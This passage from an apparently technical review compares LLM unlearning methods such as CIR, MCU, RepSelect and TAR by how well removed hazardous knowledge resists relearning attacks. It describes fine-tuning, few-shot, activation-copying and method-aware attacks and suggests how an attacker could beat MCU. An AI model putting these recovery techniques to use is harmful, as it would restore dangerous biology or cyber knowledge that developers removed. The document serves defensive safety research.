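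### Removing other directions instead

MCU could work simply because it gives the loss fewer directions to act in. To test this, Xiao and colleagues compared three runs, all with MLP breaking and CIR, that each removed $K$ directions: the usual top directions, the next $K$ principal components, or $K$ random directions.

| Directions removed | Cybersecurity ($K = 32$) | Biology ($K = 8$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
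| None (CIR only) | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| Top | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| Next $K$ components | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Random | 37.6% | 29.7% |

Removing random or middling directions made practically no difference, which rules out the idea that any smaller target would do. But this control doesn't match the amount of signal removed. Thirty-two random directions out of 4,096 contain under 1% of a typical vector, while the top 32 contain a large part of it. Removing the same amount of signal from minor directions would require many more of them, but it would test more directly whether the top directions are special for any reason other than their size.

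### Why MCU does little on its own

Without CIR, MCU lowered post-attack accuracy by less than 4 points in five of the six comparisons. This result fits poorly with the theory that motivated MCU, that forgetting is fragile because it changes the dominant directions of a module's output. If the theory is right, a loss that ignores those directions should produce robust forgetting by itself.

MCU alone may fail to move the changes into minor directions. Xiao and colleagues show that MCU shifts changes towards minor components, but they compare it with MLP breaking plus CIR. Measuring MCU without CIR in the same way would show whether the shift doesn't happen or happens but doesn't help.

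A possible explanation is that every weight update is the product of an output gradient and an activation, and MCU only affects the output gradient. The activation still contains everything that "The capital of France is" shares with "The capital of Spain is", so the edit also shifts the module's output for Madrid. The shift is in an unusual direction, which may do little harm at first. But the runs without CIR were long, and by the end, MLP breaking with MCU had raised WikiText loss by about 10% in cybersecurity and 36% in biology. Once the shift begins to damage the model's knowledge of Madrid, training on Madrid would tend to reverse it, which would also reverse it for Paris.

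Tests of the other filters support the same conclusion. The first few activation components were crucial in CIR, and filtering only the output gradients barely helped in RepSelect when the directions came from the retain set. When the directions came from the forget set, filtering only the activations worked as well as filtering only the output gradients, but that test can't show which filter matters more because both then change the update identically.

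Xiao and colleagues' own reading of CIR in terms of curvature accounts for this better than their theorems about representations do. In that approximation, a weight change survives an attack for longer when the product $\alpha_i \beta_j$ is small, where $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the attacker's texts use its activation direction and $\beta_j$ how strongly they use its output-gradient direction. Suppose that CIR's filters removed exactly the 24 activation directions and 36 gradient directions that the attacker's texts use most. Any change that got through would then have a curvature of at most

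$$\lambda \leq \alpha_{25}\,\beta_{37}$$

MCU alone does not lower $\alpha$, so the product falls far less than when a filter lowers both factors. A 100-epoch attack may also be long enough to reverse the change.

### Other models and an informed attacker

Xiao and colleagues also added MCU to MLP breaking and CIR on two other model families, and it lowered post-attack accuracy on both. On Gemma2-9B, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 24.3% in cybersecurity and from 33.3% to 28.1% in biology. On Qwen3-8B, it fell from 41.7% to 36.4% in cybersecurity, from 35.5% to 26.1% in biology and from 40.6% to 30.9% on the dates.

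Some of these gains come from deeper forgetting rather than greater resistance to the attack. For Gemma on biology, the attack raised accuracy by 5.5 points without MCU and 5.1 points with it, so nearly all of MCU's advantage existed before the attack. Qwen on cybersecurity is a better example of resistance, because the versions with and without MCU started within a point of each other and MCU cut the rise from 13.7 points to 7.4.

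The attack that copies the original model's MLP activations also recovered less accuracy with MCU, reaching 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology, compared with 35.8% and 31.8% for CIR alone. Xiao and colleagues call this attack a strictly stronger threat than ordinary fine-tuning because the attacker has more information, but it recovered slightly more than fine-tuning in biology and slightly less in cybersecurity.

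This attack may also be particularly weak against MCU, because it minimises the squared difference between the two models' activations, and dominant components have the largest values. The attack therefore mostly reduces differences along the directions that MCU is designed to leave unchanged. An attacker who knew about MCU would rescale the errors so that minor components counted as much as dominant ones, but Xiao and colleagues did not try this.

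### How RepSelect works

RepSelect filters both sides of the update, as CIR does, but it waits until it has seen the whole forget set. An earlier abstract by Sondej and colleagues described a version that filtered activations and output gradients directly. The current version works on the weight gradient:

1. Attach a small adapter, a set of extra trainable matrices, to the MLP modules and train it for one epoch to reproduce the forget set.
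2. With the adapter in place, run the forget set through the model once and add up the weight gradients that would make its texts less likely.
3. Remove the adapter.
4. In each module, find the strongest directions of the accumulated gradient and damp them.
5. Apply the result to the original weights as a single update.

A briefly trained adapter makes the model display the behaviour before RepSelect removes it. For example, a model may rarely flatter its users unless someone prompts or fine-tunes it to. Without the adapter, its activations on a flattering reply may not contain much of the flattery that a developer wants to remove, so the update would change something else. Once the adapter brings out this tendency, the gradients show which weights contribute to it.

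RepSelect finds the strongest directions with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Since the weight gradient is a sum of products of output gradients and activations, one decomposition supplies directions for both. These directions differ slightly from CIR's because tokens with large output gradients count for more. On biology texts in Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 directions overlapped by 65% with the top 50 principal components of the activations. Sondej and colleagues found no benefit from tracking the activations separately.

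CIR deletes each chosen direction. RepSelect weakens it in proportion to its strength. Let $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_k$ be the top $k$ singular values, with $k = 512$ by default, and let $\mathbf{v}_i$ be the matching activation directions. The damped activation is

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_i}\right)\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v}_i \rangle\, \mathbf{v}_i$$

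The filter keeps a fraction $\sigma_k / \sigma_i$ of the component along direction $i$. With three singular values of 100, 10 and 1, it keeps 1% of the strongest direction, 10% of the next and all of the weakest. The same formula applies to output gradients. Because these operations are linear, the software can damp the rows and columns of the finished gradient without modifying individual activations.

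Damping both sides has a larger effect than the formula suggests, because the gradient's input and output directions come in pairs:

| Direction | Original strength | After damping the activation side | After damping both sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weakest | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damping one side makes the three directions equal. Damping both sides reverses their order, so the direction that was a hundred times as strong as the weakest ends up a hundredth as strong as it. Sondej and colleagues note that this is the same as damping one side by the square of the singular values.

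RepSelect makes only one update because repeated passes didn't consistently help. The version in the main experiments doesn't train on retain texts, so the filter alone has to limit the damage.

### The curvature argument for a stronger filter

Sondej and colleagues now recommend a different version from the one in their main experiments. It takes the directions from the gradient on harmless retain texts and divides by the squares of the singular values. They justify it with a standard optimisation problem, which is to find the weight change that causes the most forgetting for a fixed amount of disruption on retain texts. With $G$ for the forget-set gradient, the approximate solution is

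$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\, G\, \Sigma_a^{-1}$$

$\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how much the activations and output gradients vary along each direction on the harmless retain texts. Multiplying by their inverses divides the component along each direction by that variance. The recommended version squares the singular values of the retain gradient because the squares approximate these variances.

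To see the difference, suppose the forget-set gradient has a strength of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. The retain texts have singular values of 10 and 1 along the same directions, so their variances are 100 and 1. In each direction, disruption is the variance times the square of the movement, and forgetting is the gradient's strength times the movement. In the last column, the three updates are rescaled to cause the same disruption.

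| Filter | Movement along the two directions | Forgetting at equal disruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $(10, 1)$ | 1.43 |
| Divide by the singular value | $(1, 1)$ | 1.55 |
| Divide by its square | $(0.1, 1)$ | 2.00 |

The best update still moves a little along the shared direction, because that direction contributes to forgetting. CIR would delete the direction entirely and reach only 1.41 here. So the argument supports squaring, and it also supports damping the direction rather than deleting it.

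The optimisation argument is a better justification than the one Sondej and colleagues give elsewhere, that retain texts are safe because RepSelect avoids the directions they use. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 400 principal components of the forget-set activations account for only about 28% of the variance on harmless biology texts, so most of that variance lies outside the filtered directions. The optimisation argument doesn't require the retain texts to fit inside the top directions, because it concerns only how to allocate a limited amount of disruption.

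Xiao and colleagues apply nearly the same mathematics to the attacker's texts. High curvature on those texts means that an attack will quickly reverse a change, whereas high curvature on the retain texts means that the change does damage. A single filter can serve both purposes to the extent that the two sets of texts rely on the same directions, which is not guaranteed.

In separate tests without the adapter, the recommended version was the best or close to the best in all 15 model-dataset combinations. Its largest advantages were outside WMDP. When Qwen 3.5 9B unlearned facts about real people, the probability of the right answer after the attack was 23.8% with directions from the retain set and 37.5% with directions from the forget set, both with squared damping. That dataset has about 80 passages on each of ten people, so the directions that identify a person recur often enough to rank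 among the common ones, and a filter based on the forget set would protect them. The attacks described below all targeted the original version, so the recommended one has had less testing.

### The main comparison

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses 2.4 billion of its 15.7 billion weights for each token. The five datasets covered WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity, facts about real people, replies describing animal abuse, and sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing whatever they say). They compared RepSelect with Gradient Difference, NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO that doesn't need a copy of the original model), and UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

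Every method had the same disruption limit. Unlearning had to stop before the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on WikiText and the original model's exceeded 0.01, where 0 means the predictions are identical. Each method also got 30 tuning trials on each combination to minimize the score after the attack. This set-up is fairer than the original test of CIR, where the baselines were allowed more disruption but got less tuning.

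The score is the average probability the model gives to each token of the correct or harmful answer. The test is not multiple choice, so the score has no 25% guessing baseline. The attacker fine-tuned the model for 10 epochs on examples that were not in the test, and the reported score is the highest reached during the attack.

RepSelect had the lowest score after fine-tuning in all 15 combinations. Its drop was 4 to 40 times the best baseline's, with a median of 10. The first version of the paper, by Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), covered fewer kinds of data and put the range at 4 to 50. As with CIR, the multiple says as much about how little the baselines achieved as about RepSelect. The absolute figures for biology on Llama are easier to interpret:

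| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary biology pages | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on WikiText | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |

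After the main attack, RepSelect scores 13.0 points below the original model and NPO scores 2.0 points below. The original model went through the same attack, so new learning isn't counted as recovered knowledge. Rounding and training on harmless text restored almost nothing.

These results are weaker evidence about NPO, which had barely removed any knowledge before the attack. NPO and the other baselines need more disruption than the budget allows, and a method that looks weak under a tight budget might be robust under a larger one. Sondej and colleagues therefore repeated the test with budgets from 0.003 to 0.3. The baselines never got below 11.0% after the attack. RepSelect scored 7.7% at the smallest budget and 0.5% at the largest, though the largest budgets considerably reduced the model's general ability.

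Another test measured whether the models could write the answers given only the question. After the attack, the original Llama model produced 28.3% of the words in the reference answer, compared with 25.2% for NPO, the best baseline, and 16.9% for RepSelect. Common words such as "the" count as matches, so a model with no knowledge of the subject would still score above zero, and it is hard to say how much of the 16.9% reflects knowledge.

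### Prompts and attackers who know the method

Attackers who can't change the weights can still put worked examples in the prompt. Sondej and colleagues tested this on two models by adding five examples before each question. They tuned the models separately for this attack. The table shows the baseline that did best in each case.

| Model and target | RepSelect | Best baseline | Original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
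| Llama, biology | 0.1% | 14.8% (SimNPO) | 51.7% |
| Llama, animal abuse | 1.3% | 2.0% (Gradient Difference) | 20.0% |
| Qwen, biology | 0.0% | 7.3% (RMU) | 16.3% |
| Qwen, animal abuse | 0.0% | 0.9% (RMU) | 14.4% |

In biology, the examples undid some of the other methods' unlearning. On Llama, the score after NPO rose from 13.9% without examples to 51.1% with them, almost the original model's score. On animal abuse, the best baseline was nearly as good as RepSelect. Doubling the number of examples changed RepSelect's results little.

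The near-zero biology scores may be too low to be explained by lost facts alone. Sondej and colleagues describe the measure as accuracy in one place and as the average probability of the answer's tokens in another. Under either description, a model that had lost the facts but could still follow a question-and-answer format should score well above 0.1%, by guessing between options or by predicting the ordinary words in an answer. Unlearning may have disturbed how the model responds to biology questions generally, which wouldn't show up on WikiText.

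They then tested an attacker who knows how RepSelect works. The attacker estimates the same directions from the relearning data and damps them in each training step, so that the attack changes the part of the weights that RepSelect edited.

| Model and target | After unlearning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Informed attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, biology | 1.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Llama, animal abuse | 12.8% | 17.8% | 13.8% |
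| Qwen, biology | 2.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen, animal abuse | 9.0% | 18.3% | 10.2% |

Knowing the method didn't help the attacker, and neither did training only outside the top 512 directions. Both attacks move the attacker's updates to where RepSelect makes its own, so they test only a narrow range of attacks. On Qwen, RMU scored lower than RepSelect on animal abuse after the informed attack (4.8%), though the models had been tuned against ordinary fine-tuning.

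Sondej and colleagues left out jailbreaks, arguing that these target refusal training, which their models don't use. That reasoning is only partly right, because *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that adversarial text alone recovered much of the biology score of a model trained with RMU, which isn't refusal training either. Few-shot prompts are a much simpler attack than an automated search for adversarial text, so RepSelect's resistance to such a search is unknown.

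The RepSelect paper doesn't include circuit breakers among its baselines. Sondej and colleagues group them with RMU and use RMU to represent both. Sondej and Yang's claim that CIR has a thirtyfold advantage over circuit breakers therefore can't be extended to RepSelect. The RepSelect paper doesn't compare RepSelect with CIR or MCU either, and the three can't be ranked from the published figures because the measures and budgets differ.

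### Tendencies as well as facts

CIR could protect a tendency that runs through the whole forget set from being unlearned, since the tendency would be one of the common directions. RepSelect reduces this problem by damping those directions instead of deleting them. Taking the directions from the retain set reduces it further, especially when the retain texts closely match the forget texts. The sycophancy dataset pairs flattering replies with neutral replies to the same prompts. In the earlier example, flattering replies had activations such as $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 1)$, with flattery in the first entry. Neutral replies on the same topics would have activations $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. Their common directions are the topics, so a filter based on them would leave the flattery entry in the update.

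The results on tendencies also show most clearly why a test has to include an attack. On animal abuse, the baselines matched RepSelect before the attack, but a single epoch of fine-tuning almost completely reversed their effect. In biology, the baselines had removed little knowledge even before the attack.

RepSelect did better than the baselines on tendencies, but the remaining protection is modest. On Llama, the probability of the abusive replies was 15.6% in the original model, 12.8% after RepSelect, and 17.8% after the attack. The final figure is higher than the original model's, but fine-tuning the original on abusive replies would raise its probability too. Sondej and colleagues report a 13% relative reduction on this dataset compared with the original after the same attack.

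They argue that such reductions compound. If each token is 13% less likely, a 50-token answer keeps only $0.87^{50}$, or about 0.1%, of its original probability. This applies only to one exact answer. An abusive reply can be worded in many ways, and the calculation doesn't show how often the model would write a different one. Having people or a classifier rate the model's freely written replies would be a better test of its tendency to be abusive.

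Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, question whether one objective can unlearn both hazardous knowledge and toxic language. They used a variant of RMU for hazardous knowledge, but applying the same objective to toxic language reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They then trained a small classifier at each of several layers to find the direction that separates toxic from harmless text. Most pairs of these directions had a cosine below 0.5, so no single direction captured toxicity throughout the model. An objective that pushed the activations on toxic text away from each layer's own direction cut toxicity by 6–24%. They measured this reduction without a relearning attack, and RepSelect's results on animal abuse show how much such an attack can change the results.

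RepSelect uses the same loss and filter for facts and tendencies, which seems to count against their view. But the effect of its adapter varies widely. Leaving the adapter out made no difference on WMDP, where the model readily shows its knowledge, but reduced the improvement by between 14% and 66% on the other three datasets. One of those three consists of facts about real people, so the adapter's effect may depend on how readily a model displays something rather than on whether it is a fact or a tendency.

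## What unlearning costs in general performance, data and computing

RepSelect outperformed competing methods under a fixed limit on how far the model's predictions for WikiText could change. That limit is a proxy for preserving everything else a user might want from the model, such as working code or accurate answers about vaccines. Whether unlearning is practical depends on how good such proxies are, how much computing time it takes, and how much work it takes to write a forget set.

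### What each measure of disruption misses

Researchers usually report the change in WikiText loss as a percentage, which is hard to interpret. A model with a loss of 2 per token typically gives the true next token a probability of about 0.135. A 20% rise in the loss lowers that probability by a third, to about 0.091. A 0.1% rise lowers it by only 0.2%.

Because the loss averages logarithms, a few very bad predictions can raise it substantially. If the probability of one token in a hundred falls to one in ten billion and the other 99 stay the same, the average loss rises by about 10%. Improvements on some predictions can also offset damage to others in the average. In one run with CIR and MCU, Xiao and colleagues recorded a WikiText loss 0.09% below the original model's, although the run had already lowered cybersecurity accuracy to chance.

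The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which set the limit for RepSelect, compares the two models' predictions directly. At each token it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\, \log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over all possible next tokens. If the original model gives two words a probability of 50% each and the edited model gives them 57% and 43%, the divergence is about 0.01. RepSelect's limit of 0.01 therefore allows a shift of about this size at every token. If the two words really are equally common, the average loss also rises by 0.01, which is 0.5% of a loss of 2. By this rough conversion, the limit is about five times as loose as the 0.1% at which Sondej and Yang stopped CIR.

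Sondej and colleagues chose KL divergence as their measure of damage because it was less noisy than the loss and rose almost steadily during unlearning. Any change in the model's predictions makes it positive, so improvements can't cancel out damage. But it also counts harmless changes, such as a new preference for "large" over "big".

Both measures, as used here, cover only Wikipedia articles. MMLU tests academic knowledge more directly, but a model can pick the right option and still write badly. Guessing alone would score 25% on MMLU. Unlearning biology with RMU lowered the score from 65.1% to 45.5%, which removed about half of the original model's advantage over guessing.

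Measures of general performance can disagree sharply, so checking only WikiText loss can miss damage. When Xiao and colleagues combined RMU with CIR and sharpness-aware minimisation to unlearn biology, WikiText loss rose by only 0.6%, but MMLU fell to 57.2%.

### Fixing the budget before comparing methods

Almost any unlearning method can remove more knowledge if it is allowed to damage the model more. When Sondej and colleagues varied the KL limit, looser limits made RepSelect more robust but also lowered general performance further. The MMLU score, originally 71.3%, was between 68.7% and 70.4% at limits up to 0.03, but fell to 61.4% at a limit of 0.1 and to 49.4% at 0.3. A researcher who chose the limit after seeing these results could make RepSelect look either extremely robust or nearly harmless to general performance. Choosing the limit beforehand and applying it to every method prevents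 this.

Methods held to the same limit on KL divergence can still damage general performance by different amounts. In the same sweep, the baselines' MMLU scores stayed between 68% and 72% at every limit. At a KL divergence of 0.3, RepSelect had therefore lowered the model's MMLU score by about 22 points and the baselines by at most about 3, although all of them had changed the WikiText predictions by a similar amount. Much of RepSelect's damage must be in areas that WikiText hardly tests. This fits RepSelect's suspiciously low scores on biology questions with worked examples.

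At the limit of 0.01 used in the main comparison, the loss in general performance is much smaller. Sondej and colleagues describe it as within 1–2% on MMLU, which is a reasonable summary of their two sets of results. Their table for three models shows falls of 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, while the sweep suggests a fall of 0.9 to 2.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The original Llama model scored 64.0% in the table and 71.3% in the sweep, so the two tests must have used different questions or a different format.

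### The cost of each method

Xiao and colleagues gave each method its own WikiText limit to make forgetting roughly equal, so the table shows roughly how much general performance Llama 3.1 8B lost under each method for a similar amount of forgetting. The last row comes from the separate RepSelect experiments.

| Method | Cybersecurity: MMLU | Cybersecurity: rise in WikiText loss | Biology: MMLU | Biology: rise in WikiText loss |
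| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 65.1% | – | 65.1% | – |
| Gradient Difference | 61.3% | 50.3% | 56.1% | 52.8% |
| NPO | 60.6% | 57.8% | 51.9% | 41.9% |
| RMU | 52.8% | 20.7% | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 0.6% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 13.2% | 58.7% | 36.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 0.1% | 64.8% | 0.1% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 0.1% | 64.5% | 0.1% |
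| RepSelect | – | – | 63.8% (originally 64.0%) | KL limit of 0.01 |

The WikiText figures partly reflect the limits chosen for the runs. Many are just above a round number because the run stopped when it crossed its limit, and a lower limit might sometimes have been enough. Adding CIR to MLP breaking would still help under any sensible limit, because it led to more forgetting on both topics and much less damage on both measures.

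Gradient Difference and RMU are harder to rank because, for both topics, RMU did less damage on WikiText but more on MMLU. This may be because the gradient ascent in Gradient Difference pushes some tokens' probabilities extremely low, which raises the average loss without changing many multiple-choice answers. RMU may also push activations towards a random point more often on academic questions than on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

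CIR does not always protect general performance either. When RMU unlearned the historical dates, MMLU was 56.8% without CIR and 57.1% with it. The run with CIR reached its WikiText limit, which was unusually loose at about 10%. A filter makes each step less harmful, but a long enough run can still do a lot of damage.

The small loss with MLP breaking and CIR may also be specific to Llama. Xiao and colleagues do not report Qwen3-8B's original MMLU score, but the model scored 75.7% after unlearning cybersecurity with this method and 73.4% after unlearning biology. Unless unlearning cybersecurity raised the score, unlearning biology lowered it by at least 2.3 points, compared with 0.3 for Llama.

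### Damage that averages hide

MMLU covers 57 subjects, including virology and computer security. If each subject counts equally, a 25-point fall in virology alone lowers the average by only 0.4 points. The 0.3-point fall from MLP breaking with CIR on biology could therefore mean a tiny loss in every subject or a 17-point loss in virology alone.

In 2024, Li and colleagues' method removed some knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, although Zephyr-7B's MMLU average fell by only 1.5 points. They had tried to limit such losses by writing questions mainly about offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures would hurt legitimate users. But they also included questions about viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, while acknowledging that these vectors have significant benefits for gene therapy. A model that forgets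 this material will be less useful to a gene therapy researcher, even if its MMLU average is unchanged.

More recent results give little information about individual subjects. Sondej and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 57 ordinary biology web pages and counted how many words of the real continuation it produced. The original model produced 31.3% and RepSelect's version 30.8%, and no method lowered the score by more than 0.6 percentage points. This is some evidence that unlearning preserves general knowledge of biology, but few of the pages are likely to concern viruses, and many of the matches are common words.

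Training a model on texts from a neighbouring field does not guarantee that it will retain its knowledge of that field. Sondej and Yang found that models trained with Gradient Difference often became worse on held-out pages from the retain set, even though they were trained on other pages from the same collection. Developers should therefore report separate scores for neighbouring fields, using texts that were not in the retain training.

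Another kind of damage appears only when a harmless question contains a term from the forget set. Suppose a developer has removed facts about Paris, and a user asks, "A train leaves Paris at three and travels for two hours. When does it arrive?" The answer requires no knowledge of Paris. But RMU may distort the model's activations at "Paris" and at every later token, so the model could add two to three incorrectly. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports that a single such term in a harmless question can make an unlearned model misbehave.

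Ordinary benchmarks contain few harmless questions that mention forget-set terms, so they understate the damage from unlearning. A better test would insert these terms into questions that the model normally answers correctly and count the new mistakes. CIR should cause few mistakes with a common term such as "virus", because its filter removes directions that many forget texts share. A rare term, such as the name of one strain, could pass through the filter and lead to mistakes on harmless questions that mention it.

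### Computing time

Unlearning a few hundred facts takes little computing. Sondej and Yang ran their experiments on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Excluding the evaluations after each epoch, CIR's best runs took 251 seconds for 112 biology facts and 201 seconds for 165 cybersecurity facts, or 2.24 and 1.22 seconds per fact. Most of the difference in time per fact comes from the number of epochs, which was 16 for biology and 10 for cybersecurity. Each epoch took about 0.14 seconds per biology fact and 0.12 seconds per cybersecurity fact.

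The times including evaluations were:

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIR | 5 minutes, 16 epochs | 5 minutes, 10 epochs |
| Circuit breakers | 16 minutes, 95 epochs | 45 minutes, 161 epochs |
| Gradient Difference | 106 minutes, 409 epochs | 14 minutes, 31 epochs |

CIR was fastest because it ran for fewer epochs, although each epoch took nearly twice as long as one with circuit breakers. The stopping rules also favoured CIR here, because its disruption limit was much tighter than the baselines'.

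A RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes. A search over 30 settings, each with its own attack, takes 3.6 hours for RepSelect and 4.9 hours for a baseline, or about 7 and 10 minutes per setting. Sondej and colleagues instead compare a single RepSelect run with the median time for a full baseline search. RepSelect's larger advantage is that it can mostly avoid the search, because a developer can store its single update and apply it at different strengths until the model reaches the disruption limit. RepSelect also needs less memory. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it fitted on a GPU with 141 GB, while the baselines needed one with 180 GB.

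Testing can take longer than unlearning. In the RepSelect ablations, the relearning attack took most of each 3-to-20-minute run. The main comparison of all the methods used 945 GPU-hours, a third of them for attacks.

### Writing the forget set

GPT-4.1 wrote 20 sentences for each fact, and Sondej and Yang used three of them. Using more made unlearning worse, probably because the first sentences were the best.

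They also asked for sentences without unnecessary words. The corpus Deeb and Roger had generated earlier was wordier. There, "Paris is the capital of France" might become "In the study of European geography, Paris is the capital of France, which underlines the importance of understanding national governments," where 14 of the 20 words add nothing to the fact. The MLP breaking loss acts on those words too, so it would also damage what the model knows about geography and governments. CIR's filter removes phrases that recur throughout the forget set, but less common padding can get through.

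Sondej and Yang report that cutting such text greatly reduced disruption, but they don't give a figure. They also note that for most questions, their sentences improved on the earlier ones by less than their published example suggests. The explanation is still convincing, and editing sentences is an easy way to reduce damage.

Retain texts are much easier to obtain, since ordinary web pages will do, but CIR performs worse without them. Without retain training, and with the same 0.1% limit, accuracy after the attack was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity. In the later rerun, which included retain training, it was 29.7% and 37.2%. An elaborate retain set may not be worth the effort, at least for the baselines in the RepSelect tests. Sondej and colleagues had a language model rewrite each text about animal abuse as a closely matched harmless one, but ready-made safe replies worked about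 as well.

Removing a tendency also takes far less forget data than removing a body of facts. Ten examples of animal abuse gave RepSelect more than half of its maximum effect, and 90 gave nearly all of it. Those examples share something that the method can remove once. A hundred facts about different viruses must be removed one by one, because precisely deleting one should leave the others intact.

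Selective methods therefore need a nearly complete list of the hazardous facts. In the WMDP tests of CIR, MCU and RepSelect, every fact in the final test was also in the forget set, so the results don't show what happens to hazardous facts that the developer left out. RMU is less selective, which may be an advantage here, since the early version that Li and colleagues tested also lowered performance on their private set of more hazardous questions.

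A full list of hazardous facts to unlearn would be expensive to write. Sondej and Yang estimate that protecting against biological and cyber misuse would require orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains. They add that existing forget corpora are mostly harmless text and that better ones would take experts a lot of work. WMDP's questions cost about $55 each to develop, so a million facts at that price would cost $55 million. Plain sentences are easier to write than multiple-choice questions, but experts would still have to decide which facts to include.

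Developers couldn't publish such a list, because it would give attackers an organised collection of the facts they want and ideal training data for restoring those facts to an unlearned model. Sondej and Yang suggest that specialised bodies should coordinate writing and using the list. Keeping it secret would prevent outside researchers from repeating the unlearning or checking what the list left out.

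### A million facts

CIR takes 1.22 to 2.24 seconds to unlearn a fact from Llama 3.1 8B on one A100. At that rate, a million facts would take 14 to 26 days, or three to six hours on a hundred A100s if the work divides evenly. Even for a model many times larger, unlearning would take much less computing than the original training.

The rate probably won't hold, though. The activations and output gradients that CIR saves in each epoch took up to 48 GB of memory for at most a few hundred facts, so storing them the same way for a million facts would take roughly 300,000 GB. Developers could avoid this by using a sample or keeping running totals, but they would first have to check that the filter still worked as well as before.

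Disruption is a harder problem. The original experiment removed 112 biology facts while limiting the rise in WikiText loss to 0.1%, and a million facts is about 9,000 times as many. For small changes to a well-trained model, the loss rises roughly with the square of how far the weights move. If the updates for different facts are unrelated, their squared lengths add up, so the damage grows in proportion to the number of facts. If removing the 112 facts had raised the loss by the full 0.1%, removing a million would raise it by about 900%. The approximation would break down long before that point, so this isn't a prediction, but a limit that is ample for a hundred facts could be far too small for a million. If the updates share directions, the damage would grow even faster.

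The updates would also be harder to keep separate. A million facts can't each have their own direction in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so many would share rare directions with one another and with harmless facts. Removing the 24 most common directions would not separate them.

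## Other ways to keep removed knowledge from returning

Projecting common directions out of the update is one way to make forgetting last. Researchers have also tried rehearsing the attack during unlearning, copying the unlearned model into new weights, and keeping hazardous text out of the original training. The published results don't show how these approaches rank, because each group ran its own attacks on its own models. The attacks range from 20 training steps on two examples to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, and the models range from 14 million to about eight billion weights.

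### Rehearsing the attack

A developer can run a relearning attack before anyone else does and train the model to withstand it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version of this Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It works as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, which need not be robust.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
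3. On the attacked copy, compute a loss that is low if the copy still can't produce the hazardous text.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original model, together with a gradient that preserves its behaviour on retain texts.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks, for 750 rounds in total.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

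where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the simulated attack and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. An exact gradient would have to trace how a small change to the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed displacement. If the attack moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.3, TAR assumes that it would have moved 1.1 to 1.4.

Tamirisa and colleagues first maximised the attacker's prediction loss, but the model learned to make that loss rise sharply during the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. They switched to maximising entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With this loss, training eventually held back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

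They tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The post-attack scores are averages over all the attacks. General accuracy is the MMLU score excluding subjects related to the removed one.

| WMDP subject | Original | RMU after the attacks | TAR after the attacks | General accuracy, before and after TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
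| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR resisted recovery attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered general accuracy by 10.6 points on average. In biology, the drop was about 30% of the model's original advantage over guessing.

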